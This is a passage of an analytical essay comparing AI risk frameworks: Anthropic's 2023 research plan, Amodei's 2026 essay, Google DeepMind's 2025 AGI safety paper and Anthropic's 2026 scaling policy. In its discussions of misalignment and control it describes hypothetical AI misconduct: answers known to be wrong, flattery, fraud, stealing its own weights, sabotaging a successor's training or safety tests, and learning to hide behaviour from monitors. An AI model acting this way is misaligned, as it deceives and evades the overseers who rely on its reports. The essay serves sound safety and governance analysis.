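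The order is also hard to reconcile with the prediction that the two risks compound. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is moderately hard. The chance of a catastrophic failure is 10 per cent if developers take their time and 20 per cent if they race, and a race has a 50 per cent chance of happening. The overall chance of failure is then 15 per cent, and preventing a race would cut it by five percentage points. If alignment is easy, the two figures might be 0.1 and 0.2 per cent, and preventing a race would cut the overall chance by only 0.05 points. Preventing a race would then reduce the risk of alignment failure a hundred times as much in the harder case, where Anthropic's plan did not mention structural risks. The calculation leaves out the direct harm from disruption, such as mass unemployment, which could be equally bad in both cases.

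The timing of the pivot is also a problem. Anthropic would pivot only once it had evidence that alignment is easy. But if the worst scenarios can look like the best until very powerful systems exist, Anthropic could not be confident that alignment was easy until somebody had built and tested such systems. By then, those systems would already be changing jobs and the balance of power.

Anthropic has a good defence based on comparative advantage. It had limited staff, and few organisations outside the leading developers could train large models or study them from the inside. Finance ministries and universities already employed people who understood unemployment. An interpretability researcher who moved to labour policy would probably have made a mediocre economist and left a post that was hard to fill. Better alignment techniques also weaken the compounding effect, because a developer in a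 hurry is less likely to skip a safety method that is well understood and easy to apply. And the "pivot" concerned the company's main effort. Anthropic already had a research programme on societal impacts, so it was not proposing to ignore disruption in the meantime. This defence shows that Anthropic's position was not flatly inconsistent, but it doesn't show that the company had struck the right balance.

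Disruption, however, can come before researchers settle how hard alignment is. They had not settled it by late 2025, when Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team, wrote *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. He used his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, on which building a steam engine is near the easy end and the Apollo moon programme is much harder. Hubinger thought current models were mostly well aligned, but that the problem could still turn out to be as hard as Apollo, because people could still check what those models did by reading it, and the harder task of supervising systems smarter than their supervisors had not yet begun. Early in 2026, Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, similarly said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode".

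*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that junior posts made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as its use of AI agents grew. By August, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. The smaller share does not mean that anybody lost a job or that Anthropic hired fewer junior people in total, and an AI company is not a typical employer. Still, this is an early form of the disruption that Anthropic described in 2023, and it arrived while the alignment question was open.

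Anthropic later weakened the argument from comparative advantage. It had justified building frontier models partly by arguing that safety researchers need to work closely with them. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the same logic applies to research on security, the economy and society. A developer can see within days that accountants have started giving its model a new task, while a labour ministry might learn of it from a survey a year later. However, Anthropic can publish usage data for outside economists to analyse more easily than it can lend outsiders an unreleased model. It therefore still has some reason to keep its own staff on alignment.

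The company's alignment work could also add to disruption. Research on frontier models requires somebody to build them, and a capable new developer gives the others a reason to hurry. When the essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Anthropic why it was releasing its model, Claude, since this seemed only to intensify an arms race. Anthropic had acknowledged the trade-off in the essay. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and begun to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Because of this delay, Claude did not set a new standard for rivals to beat, but its release still gave them one more competitor. Anthropic therefore has reason to study races between developers from the beginning, whatever it learns about alignment.

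### Six research directions and the people they serve

Anthropic listed six directions for its safety research in 2023. Five of them address alignment.

| Direction | What the researchers do | Source of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | Reverse-engineer a model's computations, as one might an unknown computer program | Alignment |
| Scalable oversight | Use AI to help people supervise systems whose work they cannot judge alone | Alignment |
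| Process-oriented learning | Reward a model for following steps that people understand, instead of for the result | Alignment |
| Understanding generalisation | Trace a model's behaviour back to its training data, to learn whether it is copying a text or has acquired a lasting tendency | Alignment |
| Testing for dangerous failure modes | Train traits such as deception into small, harmless models on purpose, and study how they develop | Alignment |
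| Societal impacts and evaluations | Measure what models can do, how people might use them and how they affect the economy | Disruption, with some misuse and alignment |

Even the sixth direction was at first mostly about how models behave. Anthropic cited three pieces of finished work: a study of how large models acquire capabilities that surprise their developers, methods of probing models for offensive output, and a finding that models can follow instructions to reduce bias and stereotyping. It said it was also studying economic impact but gave no results. None of the examples dealt with competition between developers or power between nations.

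Anthropic meant its societal impacts work to give policymakers and researchers the "insights and tools" to reduce societal harms and spread the benefits of AI widely. The work therefore produces information that others have to act on. If the interpretability team discovers that a model is deceptive, Anthropic can decide not to release it. If the societal impacts team discovers that law firms have stopped training junior lawyers, the remedy may lie with a bar association or a legislature. Anthropic could also respond by changing its product, but in 2023 it described no finding about society that would lead it to do so. Anthropic thus hands the problem to others, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it said "societies" would have to decide, but Anthropic's approach is more helpful because it also gives them evidence about the problem.

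Anthropic's societal impacts team was still small in December 2025, with nine of the company's more than 2,000 employees, according to The Verge's *The tiny team trying to keep AI from destroying everything*. That count excludes the company's economists, who worked in a separate group. The accompanying profile, *It's their job to keep AI from destroying everything*, reported that Anthropic's large competitors, including OpenAI and Meta, had no direct equivalent. Deep Ganguli, who leads the team, described his job as finding "inconvenient truths" that AI companies have reasons not to publicise, and sharing them with Anthropic's leadership and the outside world.

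In 2026 Anthropic expanded this work without waiting for alignment to prove easy. It combined its societal impacts team, its economic researchers and the Frontier Red Team, which tests the limits of what models can do, into a new Anthropic Institute led by co-founder Jack Clark. The institute hired specialists to study AI and the rule of law, and how very capable AI could change the nature of economic activity. Its agenda includes some plainly structural questions, such as whether AI companies and governments could control how quickly AI spreads through each sector, much as central banks use interest rates to restrain inflation. Another is who should have the power to slow AI development if systems begin to improve themselves very quickly.

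Anthropic wrote that the institute would publish its findings for governments, outside organisations and the public, and would also shape the company's own decisions. The findings are also meant to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is charged with keeping Anthropic to its mission of benefiting humanity. This is an advance on 2023, because the company now includes itself among those who should act on the research. But the agenda is a list of questions, and Anthropic did not say which answers would make it delay a product.

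Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* also supplies a scale for economic disruption, which the essay lacked. Readers choose how capable AI will become and how widely people will use it, and a model calculates what the American economy would look like in 2030. Unemployment stays within its historical range in scenarios where growth rises to at most about twice the normal rate. If the economy grows faster than it ever has, society becomes far richer, but wages and job prospects for knowledge workers get worse. Neither choice depends on how difficult alignment is, so a reader can combine a severe economic scenario with an optimistic one for safety. There is no such scale for power between nations, the other kind of disruption Anthropic meant in 2023.

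Measurement might also help the company find ways to address disruption on its own. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reported in September that chief economist Peter McCrory's team wanted to test whether Anthropic could direct its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them. McCrory said he didn't know whether this was possible.

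### Amodei's five categories

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, divided the risks again on 26 January 2026, in a 20,000-word essay that Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then listed what a national security adviser should worry about:

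- The country might have hostile goals of its own. Amodei called these "autonomy risks", and they correspond to the alignment problem of 2023.
- Terrorists or other small groups might use its people to cause destruction.
- A dictator, a government or a company might use it to seize power.
- It might trade peacefully and still cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth in very few hands.
- The rapid change it brought might destabilise society in ways that nobody had foreseen.

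Misuse thus went from a residual problem to two separate categories. Amodei separated them because different actors pose each threat. To seize power, an actor has to overcome everybody else, so the main concern is the most powerful states and companies. Destruction requires only that attack be easier than defence, so individuals could cause it too. He feared that AI would give an untrained, disturbed person the abilities of an expert virologist. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models might already be doubling or tripling the chance of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons.

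Concentration of power gained its own category only where power is seized by force, surveillance or propaganda. Amodei listed AI companies among the possible culprits, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. Power that comes from wealth falls under economic disruption, although Amodei treated it as a separate problem from lost jobs. He argued that democracy depends on the economy needing its population. If AI does most of the work, ordinary citizens lose that leverage, and a few very rich people could come to control policy without a coup.

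The order of Amodei's categories shows that he considers alignment insufficient. He asks readers to suppose that the problem of autonomy has been solved and AI systems do what people want before he discusses terrorism, and he sets all the security risks aside in the same way before he turns to the economy. Although the economy comes later in this order, his proposals for it include steps companies can take now, such as publishing data on job losses, encouraging customers to do more with the same staff, and finding new roles for their own employees. He thinks a problem of this size will ultimately need governments too, and favours progressive taxation.

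This scheme has no category for structural risk, but one of Amodei's examples of misuse involves it. Anthropic runs a filter that detects and blocks output related to biological weapons, and for some models the filter accounts for close to 5 per cent of the cost of answering users. A competitor could save that money by removing its own filter, and Amodei worried that companies would do so one after another, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The danger would still come from terrorists, but competition would have removed the protection against them. Because he sorted the risks by the final threat, his views on competition are spread across several categories.

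Near the end of the essay, Amodei returns to the 2023 idea that AI's risks can compound each other. He expected lost jobs and concentrated wealth to cause public anger and perhaps civil unrest, so people would have to face the other dangers under those conditions. He also saw a conflict between taking the time to build AI safely and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states.

That conflict creates a difficulty for Anthropic's plan for the pessimistic scenario, which was to convince the world's institutions that they must prevent dangerous AI. Amodei called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. He thought that democracies could gain a few years by denying those countries advanced chips, and could use the time to build AI more carefully. But if alignment were impossible,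 a few years of extra care would not be enough. Even if researchers proved that nobody should build such a system, governments that distrusted one another would still have to find a way to stop.

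## Google DeepMind's 2025 paper: four risk areas, two of them out of scope

Anthropic divided AI's dangers by source in 2023, and Amodei later divided them by the final threat. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025 by Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, divides them by remedy, putting two dangers in the same area if similar measures would work against both. The 145-page paper identifies four areas but plans for only two, misuse and misalignment. Samuel Albanie, one of its thirty authors, told Daniel Filan in the podcast interview *Samuel Albanie on DeepMind's AGI Safety Approach* that the goal was a research agenda for "some of the severe risks" that AGI might pose.

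### How the four areas differ

| Area | Definition | Main driver | Example from the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user deliberately instructs an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | A hacker uses AI to attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | An AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | A model gives answers that satisfy its human overseers but that it knows to be wrong |
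| Mistakes | A short sequence of outputs directly causes harm that the developer did not intend and the AI system did not foresee | The real world is complex | An AI agent burns out a power line without knowing that the line needs maintenance |
| Structural risks | Harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it | Incentives and culture | AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity loses control |

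The areas differ mainly in who, if anyone, intends harm. If the user does, the developer can limit who gets access to dangerous abilities. If the model does, the developer has to check the model's work and restrict what it can access. Ordinary testing is effective against mistakes because no one intends the harm. Structural risks come from incentives and culture, which a developer can't fix by testing or restricting a model.

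Frontier safety frameworks usually start from a feared outcome, such as a cyberattack or loss of control. In Google DeepMind's scheme, the same outcome can fall into several risk areas, depending on how it comes about. Loss of control is misuse if somebody deliberately frees an AI system from human control, and misalignment if the system escapes supervision against its developer's wishes. It is a structural risk if a society hands one decision after another to AI until people can no longer take them back. The paper plans for the first two cases but not the third.

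Shah and colleagues say the four areas are not a categorisation, because they overlap and do not cover everything. When an incident belongs to two areas, they would combine the measures for both. They do not list the harms that fall outside all four areas, but the definitions imply at least one. If a developer used its own model to rig an election, neither a user nor the model would have acted against the developer's intent, so this would be neither misuse nor misalignment. It would not be a structural risk either, because stopping that one company would have prevented the harm. Amodei included AI companies among the actors who might use AI to seize power, but that risk does not clearly belong to any of these four areas.

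### What it means for a model to know

The paper plans for misalignment but not for mistakes, and it distinguishes them by whether the AI system "knew" about the harm. Shah and colleagues use "knew" much more broadly than everyday speech, where it implies conscious awareness. They call an output misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic" reason, one present in the model or its training, that the developers would not endorse. The model need not be able to put the reason into words, as long as researchers could in principle detect it in the model's internal activity. Harm that happens for an "extrinsic" reason, one that lies in the outside world, is a mistake. For example, a model makes a mistake if it jokes about death with a user who is at a funeral and nobody has told it about the funeral.

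Misalignment in this sense often involves no plotting. A system that assesses loans is misaligned if some part of it marks applicants down for belonging to a minority. An assistant that flatters users because its trainers rewarded agreement is also misaligned. The paper also includes a trading system that believes its fraud is legitimate, because its training rewarded fraud that went undetected. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder could count as misaligned too, if its training had taught it to act on ambiguous requests without asking about them first.

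The broad definition is practical because whatever makes a model misaligned is in the model or its training, where developers can look for it. In principle, an overseer who had all the information the model had, and always judged its outputs correctly, could rule out misalignment. That overseer could still miss a mistake caused by information the model lacked. For example, doctors often pass on important information by word of mouth, and a model given only the digital records will not have it.

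### Four cases

The paper uses the burnt-out power line as an example of a mistake. If the agent had had access to the maintenance record, and its training had rewarded it for ignoring such records, the power cut would instead be a case of misalignment.

In another of the paper's examples, a misaligned model gets a criminal's help to steal its own weights, the numbers needed to run a copy of it. This involves both misalignment and misuse, so the developer would need to monitor the model and also protect the weights from thieves. The paper recommends that future research look for measures designed for such combinations.

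Which risk area this case falls under depends on how far back one traces the causes. The three companies' repeated cuts to their tests are a structural risk, since none of them could have stopped the cuts alone. The fault that destroyed the hospitals' records would be a mistake or a case of misalignment. Google DeepMind's plan might have caught the fault if it was misalignment, but would not have relieved the pressure that shortened the tests.

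A user who gradually defers to AI is the hardest of these cases to place. Suppose a man asks an assistant which phone contract to choose. The advice is good, so he asks about more and more, and after three years the assistant decides where he works, whom he sees and what he writes to his mother. He has not misused it, it has done what he and its developer wanted, and none of its advice has been wrong, but he has lost the ability to run his own life. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Google's Safety Plan*, called this the Whispering Earring problem, after a short story about an earring whose advice is always better than its wearer's own ideas. He objected that none of the risk areas fits it well. He agreed with Google DeepMind that it is a structural risk when many people together lose control in this way, but thought this label misses something important when it happens to one person.

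The paper's definition supports him. In a structural risk, changing one person's behaviour would not have prevented the harm, and this man could have stopped asking. Yet the paper's examples of structural risks include several that affect individuals, such as AI companions that distract people from genuine relationships. The same passage also describes structural risks differently, as harms that nobody intends and whose causes extend over a long time, which fits the man's case. The area therefore seems to be partly a category for slow, unintended harm of any kind.

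Mowshowitz also thought the scheme overlooked human error, where a user asks for the wrong thing and the AI system does as instructed. This gap is smaller, because the paper defines a mistake by what the AI system knew and what the developer intended. If a minister orders a tax formula based on bad economics and the model supplies it without foreseeing the harm, that can count as a mistake. Mowshowitz expected that if people solved all four areas, they could probably survive any remaining problems long enough to fix them.

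### The plans for misuse and misalignment

To prevent misuse, the developer keeps dangerous abilities away from people who would do harm with them. Researchers work out how an attacker could cause severe harm with a model, and test whether the model has the necessary abilities. If it does, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, monitors how people use it, restricts the riskiest abilities to vetted users and guards the weights. Google DeepMind does this through its Frontier Safety Framework. Testers then try to defeat the protections, with advantages such as full knowledge of how they work to make up for the much greater effort a real attacker might put in. The developer can also use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by helping power companies repair their software or looking for new pathogens in wastewater.

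Google DeepMind describes two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train a model that pursues the goals its developers intend, which requires people to judge work that may be beyond them. In "amplified oversight", AI helps them do it. For example, a lawyer would take a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few lines that a second AI system had flagged as possibly flawed. The developer trains the model on such judgements and searches for unusual situations in which it might still behave badly. The second line of defence applies if training has failed. The developer treats the model like an employee who might be a saboteur, limits its access, and has a monitor that needs little computing power pass suspicious actions to a more capable one. Research on how models work internally should strengthen both defences, but Google DeepMind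 considered it too immature to rely on.

Google DeepMind also warned that training a model on a monitor's findings may teach it to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. The company still considered monitoring useful during training, but suggested that developers may want to avoid rewarding or penalising a model for what the monitor finds.

### Everything the paper sets aside

The paper leaves out much more than the two areas in its summary.

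| Set aside | How | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Exclusion | Ordinary safety engineering already makes severe harm from mistakes very unlikely |
| Structural risks | Exclusion, with some deferral and hand-over | Each needs its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions |
| Harms that are not severe | Severity threshold | Developers can wait to observe these harms and then respond |
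| Goal drift | Deferral | Models could not yet reason or learn powerfully enough while in use |
| Novel risks from superintelligence | Deferral | Nobody knows yet which abilities such a system would have |
| Discontinuous jumps in ability | Assumption | Large jumps have been rare, both in AI and in other technologies |
| Dangerous abilities from decentralised development | Assumption | The authors expect these abilities to arise in centrally developed frontier models, but admit that this may change |

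Mistakes are out of scope because Google DeepMind thinks severe harm from them is unlikely. The paper still outlines some measures, such as keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes and having a separate system verify each action before the AI carries it out. Google DeepMind thinks severe harm is most plausible if an AI scientist develops a harmful technology without realising the danger, or if an army deploys unreliable AI because it fears falling behind.

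The military case shows a weakness in the paper's reason for excluding mistakes. Ordinary safety engineering protects people only if organisations keep using it, and competition can lead them to stop. Uber's engineers switched off their car's emergency brake partly because of competition. The crash that followed was nowhere near severe in the paper's sense, but an army at war would be under much greater pressure. Competition, a structural risk that the paper also excludes, could therefore lead organisations to remove the safeguards that are supposed to make mistakes unlikely.

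The severity threshold is deliberately vague. A harm is severe if it is consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. A self-driving car crash falls below the threshold and the permanent destruction of humanity falls above it, but where to draw the line between them is "the purview of society", according to Shah and colleagues. For lesser harms, they recommend releasing technology in stages, watching for problems and tightening the rules afterwards, because premature regulation can reduce the benefits without making anyone safer. That is reasonable for minor harms, such as a chatbot suggesting glue on pizza. However, the paper does not make clear whether its plan is meant to prevent something like an AI-assisted attack that closes one country's banks for a week.

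Goal drift means that a model's aims change after training, while people are using it. A model might reason its way to new concepts that alter what it is trying to do, and training would then no longer guarantee its behaviour. Google DeepMind's 2025 paper judged that this was some way off and called for researchers to keep monitoring how well models learn new skills while in use. It did not say what level of skill would mean the problem could no longer be deferred. Mowshowitz suspected that the paper was already wrong about the timing.

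For superintelligence, Google DeepMind relies on what it calls bootstrapping, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. This works only if the first line of defence against misalignment has succeeded. Monitoring and access controls may stop a misaligned model from causing a disaster, but they cannot make it try its best to align its successor, and people may be unable to tell if it sabotages the alignment research.

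### Smooth progress and fast progress

The paper can defer so much because it assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that AI's general abilities will not make large jumps as developers gradually increase computing power, data and research effort. The assumption allows for sudden improvements as long as they are not too large, frequent or general. In the literature on sudden gains, the paper finds only a few cases where a model went from guessing on a test to more than 90 per cent correct, and two that it describes each followed a roughly tenfold increase in computing power. If the assumption holds, developers can test their methods on each new model and will see dangerous abilities coming.

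They do not assume that progress will be slow. If AI systems do AI research, effort could increase enormously within weeks. Shah and colleagues illustrate this with a simple growth model, in which A is the efficiency of AI software, c is a fixed stock of computing power and θ is a constant:

dA/dt = θ c^λ A^γ, where γ = λ − β + 1

Here λ measures how much additional research effort helps, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If λ is greater than β, then γ is greater than 1 and growth keeps accelerating even without more computers. For computer chess, which has the best data, the paper cites an estimate of 0.83 for λ/β, with a standard error of 0.15. In several other fields the median estimate was above 1, but not by a statistically significant margin. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it may exaggerate the growth. The paper concludes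 that runaway progress is plausible and that developers should prepare for it.

If automated researchers do a year's work in two weeks, AI's abilities may rise smoothly relative to the effort, but the people responsible for safety have only two weeks to react. Filan raised this problem with Albanie and said he would expect step-by-step testing to be difficult at that speed. The paper's answer is that AI would speed up safety research too, and that at first this speedup should roughly match the one in capabilities research, since both involve tasks such as running experiments. If AI later helps capabilities research much more, the paper's plan is to put more effort into automating safety work, but it defers the question of how.

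Mowshowitz accepted that a developer should plan mainly for smooth progress, but he wanted at least a rough plan for a sudden jump. He thought Google DeepMind should decide in advance who can raise the alarm and what happens next, since there will be little time and strong pressure to carry on. He also pointed out that gradual improvement can lead to an abrupt change in behaviour. For example, a model that gets slightly better at deception each month might not try to deceive anyone until it is likely to succeed.

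The assumption about centralised development matters most for misuse. If a dangerous ability arose only when several simple components worked together, safeguards on one component would be useless, because an attacker could rebuild that component without them.

### Two reasons for leaving out structural risks

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks because each one needs its own approach and because a developer can do much less about them. They still call governance "equally if not more important" than technical work.

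Structural risks vary a great deal. Besides AI companions, the paper's examples include information that nobody can trust, the loss of people's sense of achievement, dictatorships that AI makes more stable, the possible consciousness of AI systems, and attacks whose perpetrators can deny responsibility. The paper says that some of these may not be severe, and no single measure would help with all of them. Misuse is varied too, and a defence against hackers does nothing against a virus, but blocking access to dangerous abilities helps in both cases. The lack of a common remedy for structural risks is a good reason not to have one general plan, but it does not explain why the paper has no plan for any particular structural risk, since Google DeepMind could have chosen one and given it a chapter.

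The paper's examples of structural risks do not include races between AI developers, though these would have been a natural choice. The introduction mentions them separately, warning that restraint by careful developers may achieve little if an incautious one races ahead. The paper puts this problem out of scope as well, because it requires "wider societal engagement". Google DeepMind is one of the companies in the race, so it can affect this risk more directly than most of the structural risks the paper lists.

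The claim that a developer can do little about structural risks follows almost directly from their definition, because if no single change of behaviour would have prevented a harm, one developer could not have prevented it alone. A developer may still be able to reduce these risks. In the testing example, a company could refuse to be the first to cut its tests, publish how long it tests each model, offer to keep to three months of testing if its rivals do the same, and support a law that binds everyone. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 showed that a leading developer can also stop for a while by itself. With AI companions, a developer has more influence because it decides how its own product behaves.

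Misuse also depends on what other companies do. The paper acknowledges that if one developer protects its models and others don't, an attacker can switch to a less secure system. Google DeepMind still kept misuse in scope and planned for the part it could carry out itself. It could have treated competition the same way.

A better defence of the exclusion is that structural risks develop slowly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that there is in principle "plenty of time to counteract" their causes, whereas a pathogen could spread before anyone had drawn up a plan. But slow harms can also be hard to reverse. If a tax authority let AI take over its work for fifteen years, it might have nobody left who could do the job. A dictatorship that used AI to watch every opponent might never let anyone correct it.

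"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also argues that technical work will help with structural risks. If developers learn to train models towards any target, governments can regulate models with "fuzzy specifications", rules that no programmer could write out exactly. For example, a law might require AI companions to encourage users to keep up their friendships, but it would achieve nothing if developers couldn't reliably make models do that. This is useful, but only where the remedy is a rule about how a model behaves. Better alignment techniques don't make it any easier to agree on or enforce rules about companies, such as a minimum testing period.

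### Later work on the excluded risks

Eight months after the paper appeared, *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argued that general intelligence may first emerge as a "patchwork" of many limited agents rather than in a single developer's model. Five Google DeepMind researchers wrote it, including Sébastien Krier, who had also worked on the earlier paper. For example, one agent might coordinate the work on a financial report while others look up news, extract figures from company filings and analyse trends. None of them could produce the report alone. The researchers expect businesses to assemble such groups because specialised agents are often cheaper than one very powerful model. If a group gradually became capable of almost anything a person can do, people might not notice straight away, and it would be hard to establish who was responsible for its actions.

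Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents trade with one another in a controlled market, protected by market rules, minimum safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring and outside regulation. Every agent would have an identity linked to a legal owner. Before taking on a high-risk task, an agent would have to deposit money, which it would lose if it behaved maliciously or negligently. Automatic circuit breakers, like those on stock exchanges, would slow or halt trading when activity became abnormal. Agents would also pay for harm they cause to others. For example, an agent would pay a higher fee for each entry if it filled a shared database with near-duplicates, making it slower and less accurate for everyone.

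The researchers also discuss a race between agents, similar to the one between the three companies. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so it may lose customers to careless agents. The researchers suggest safety certificates that would allow careful agents to charge more. They admit that this is difficult, because it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance. They also doubt that requiring human approval for important decisions would be enough, since a highly capable system could overwhelm or manipulate the people responsible for approving them.

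Several of these measures would work against many different harms from interacting agents, which weakens the argument that every structural risk needs its own approach. But Google DeepMind could not carry out the proposal alone. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), an earlier paper on which the proposal builds, distinguishes agent economies that people design from those that arise spontaneously, and closed ones from those open to the wider economy. By default, the result would be spontaneous and open, so somebody would have to build the controlled market and get other companies' agents to use it. The proposal is also about agents that trade with each other, so it offers little to the man who let his assistant run his life.

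Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) stays closer to the 2025 plan. Its chapter on frontier safety assesses misuse of the new model for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, as well as loss of control and possible runaway progress. Google found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, and reported that AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. This assessment is a useful check on whether safety researchers still have time to react, but it has to be repeated as models improve.

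Developers can learn little about structural risks by assessing one model. They would miss a patchwork AGI, because its dangerous abilities would appear only when many agents worked together. The three companies in the testing example could each publish a thorough report on their own model even though all three had cut testing to two weeks.

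## Anthropic's 2026 scaling policy: what one company promises and what it asks of all

Anthropic rewrote its main safety policy because of races between developers, which Google DeepMind left out of its plan. Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that commitment with two lists. The first contains measures Anthropic plans to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is more demanding and describes what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. Anthropic hopes to promote the second list by example and by lobbying, but "cannot commit to following" it alone. Four smaller revisions followed, and on 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since July, as current.

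### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

The first version, from September 2023, tied its capability thresholds to increasingly strict sets of safeguards, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which Anthropic has applied to some models since May 2025, includes filters called classifiers that block dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic left the levels above ASL-3 largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

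In a post on version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained what had gone wrong. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the thresholds turned out to be blurred. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Governments had moved slowly. Some of the safeguards Anthropic would need at higher levels might also be impossible for one company to put in place. RAND, a research institute, had described the strictest of its five levels of security for model weights as "currently not possible", and thought that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

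GovAI mentions a further problem. A company that must pause when it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it.

### The collective-action argument

Anthropic justifies having two lists by arguing that the total risk from AI depends on every developer of powerful models. A company that insists on strong safeguards may have to pause until it has them. If its competitors continue without them, dangerous models will exist anyway, and the company that paused will fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. The developers with the weakest protections will then set the pace. A pause could therefore make the world less safe, so any promise to pause should depend on what other developers do. Anthropic wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen" but was likely enough to prepare for.

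The argument is strongest for misuse. A terrorist needs only one unguarded model, so a pause by a careful company protects few people if a careless one keeps selling. The argument is weaker for misalignment, because each company's models can go wrong independently. To use invented numbers, if five developers each run a 2 per cent risk of disastrously losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does is about 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 7.8 per cent. Stopping makes matters worse only if losing that company's safety research raises the risk at each of the other four above about 2.5 per cent. Nobody knows whether it would, and a company that wants to keep selling models has an interest in believing that it would.

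The argument also assumes that competitors would behave the same way whether or not Anthropic paused. GovAI points out that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and that it might have prompted others to act, which would have reduced the disadvantage of pausing.

### Promises that depend on competitors

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic would do more. Two involve "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the policy's threshold for automating AI research.

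If Anthropic has such a model or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If Anthropic instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will match or exceed their protections, again delaying if necessary. Finally, if a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development or deployment.

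One of the three companies that kept cutting their tests could have made a similar offer, to test for three months if both the others did. But that offer would have no effect if one rival tested for three months and the other for two weeks. Neither of the two promises to delay applies to the most likely situation at the frontier, in which several companies are close together and protect their models unequally well. Anthropic writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which leaves the decision with the company.

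### The four thresholds

The core of the policy is a table that sets Anthropic's own plans beside its recommendations to the industry. In shortened form, it looks like this:

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do regardless of others | What every developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic scientific training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing its weights |
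| A model can stand in for the rare experts needed to create new kinds of such weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; recommend policies for early detection | The same, for well-funded and well-staffed attackers |
| Organisations rely heavily on models that could sabotage their work | Publish the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring in place and the overall risk | The models will not commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
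| Models automate or dramatically speed up research in fields that affect international security | Pursue ambitious security projects, log and analyse all critical AI development, test alignment, and publish externally reviewed reports | No user, employee or misaligned model will cause a catastrophe |

In the first row, the two lists are nearly the same. Anthropic expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends to others, but does not guarantee this because attackers adapt.

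Anthropic's plan for itself and its recommendations for the industry first diverge in the second row. This row covers weapons that could do as much harm as Covid-19 or more. Designing one currently requires a kind of specialist of whom there may be only hundreds in the world. The attackers are teams with millions of dollars and members who have recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly RAND's fourth level of security, which GovAI describes as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. Its own plan mentions only protections at least as strong as ASL-3, although its old policy committed it to the higher standard, at least on paper.

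For now, the danger in the third row is greatest inside AI companies. A model that writes much of a company's code might tamper with the training of its successor, or with the tests meant to show that the successor is safe. Anthropic plans to address this danger by reporting on it. In the misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the safety argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment. Critics can challenge each claim separately, which is harder to do with a general assurance.

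Version 3.0 also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy, and references to cyber operations, which Anthropic had been assessing without making them a formal category. GovAI found no explanation for the removals and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought these risks likely to cause a catastrophe.

### The balance of power as a threshold

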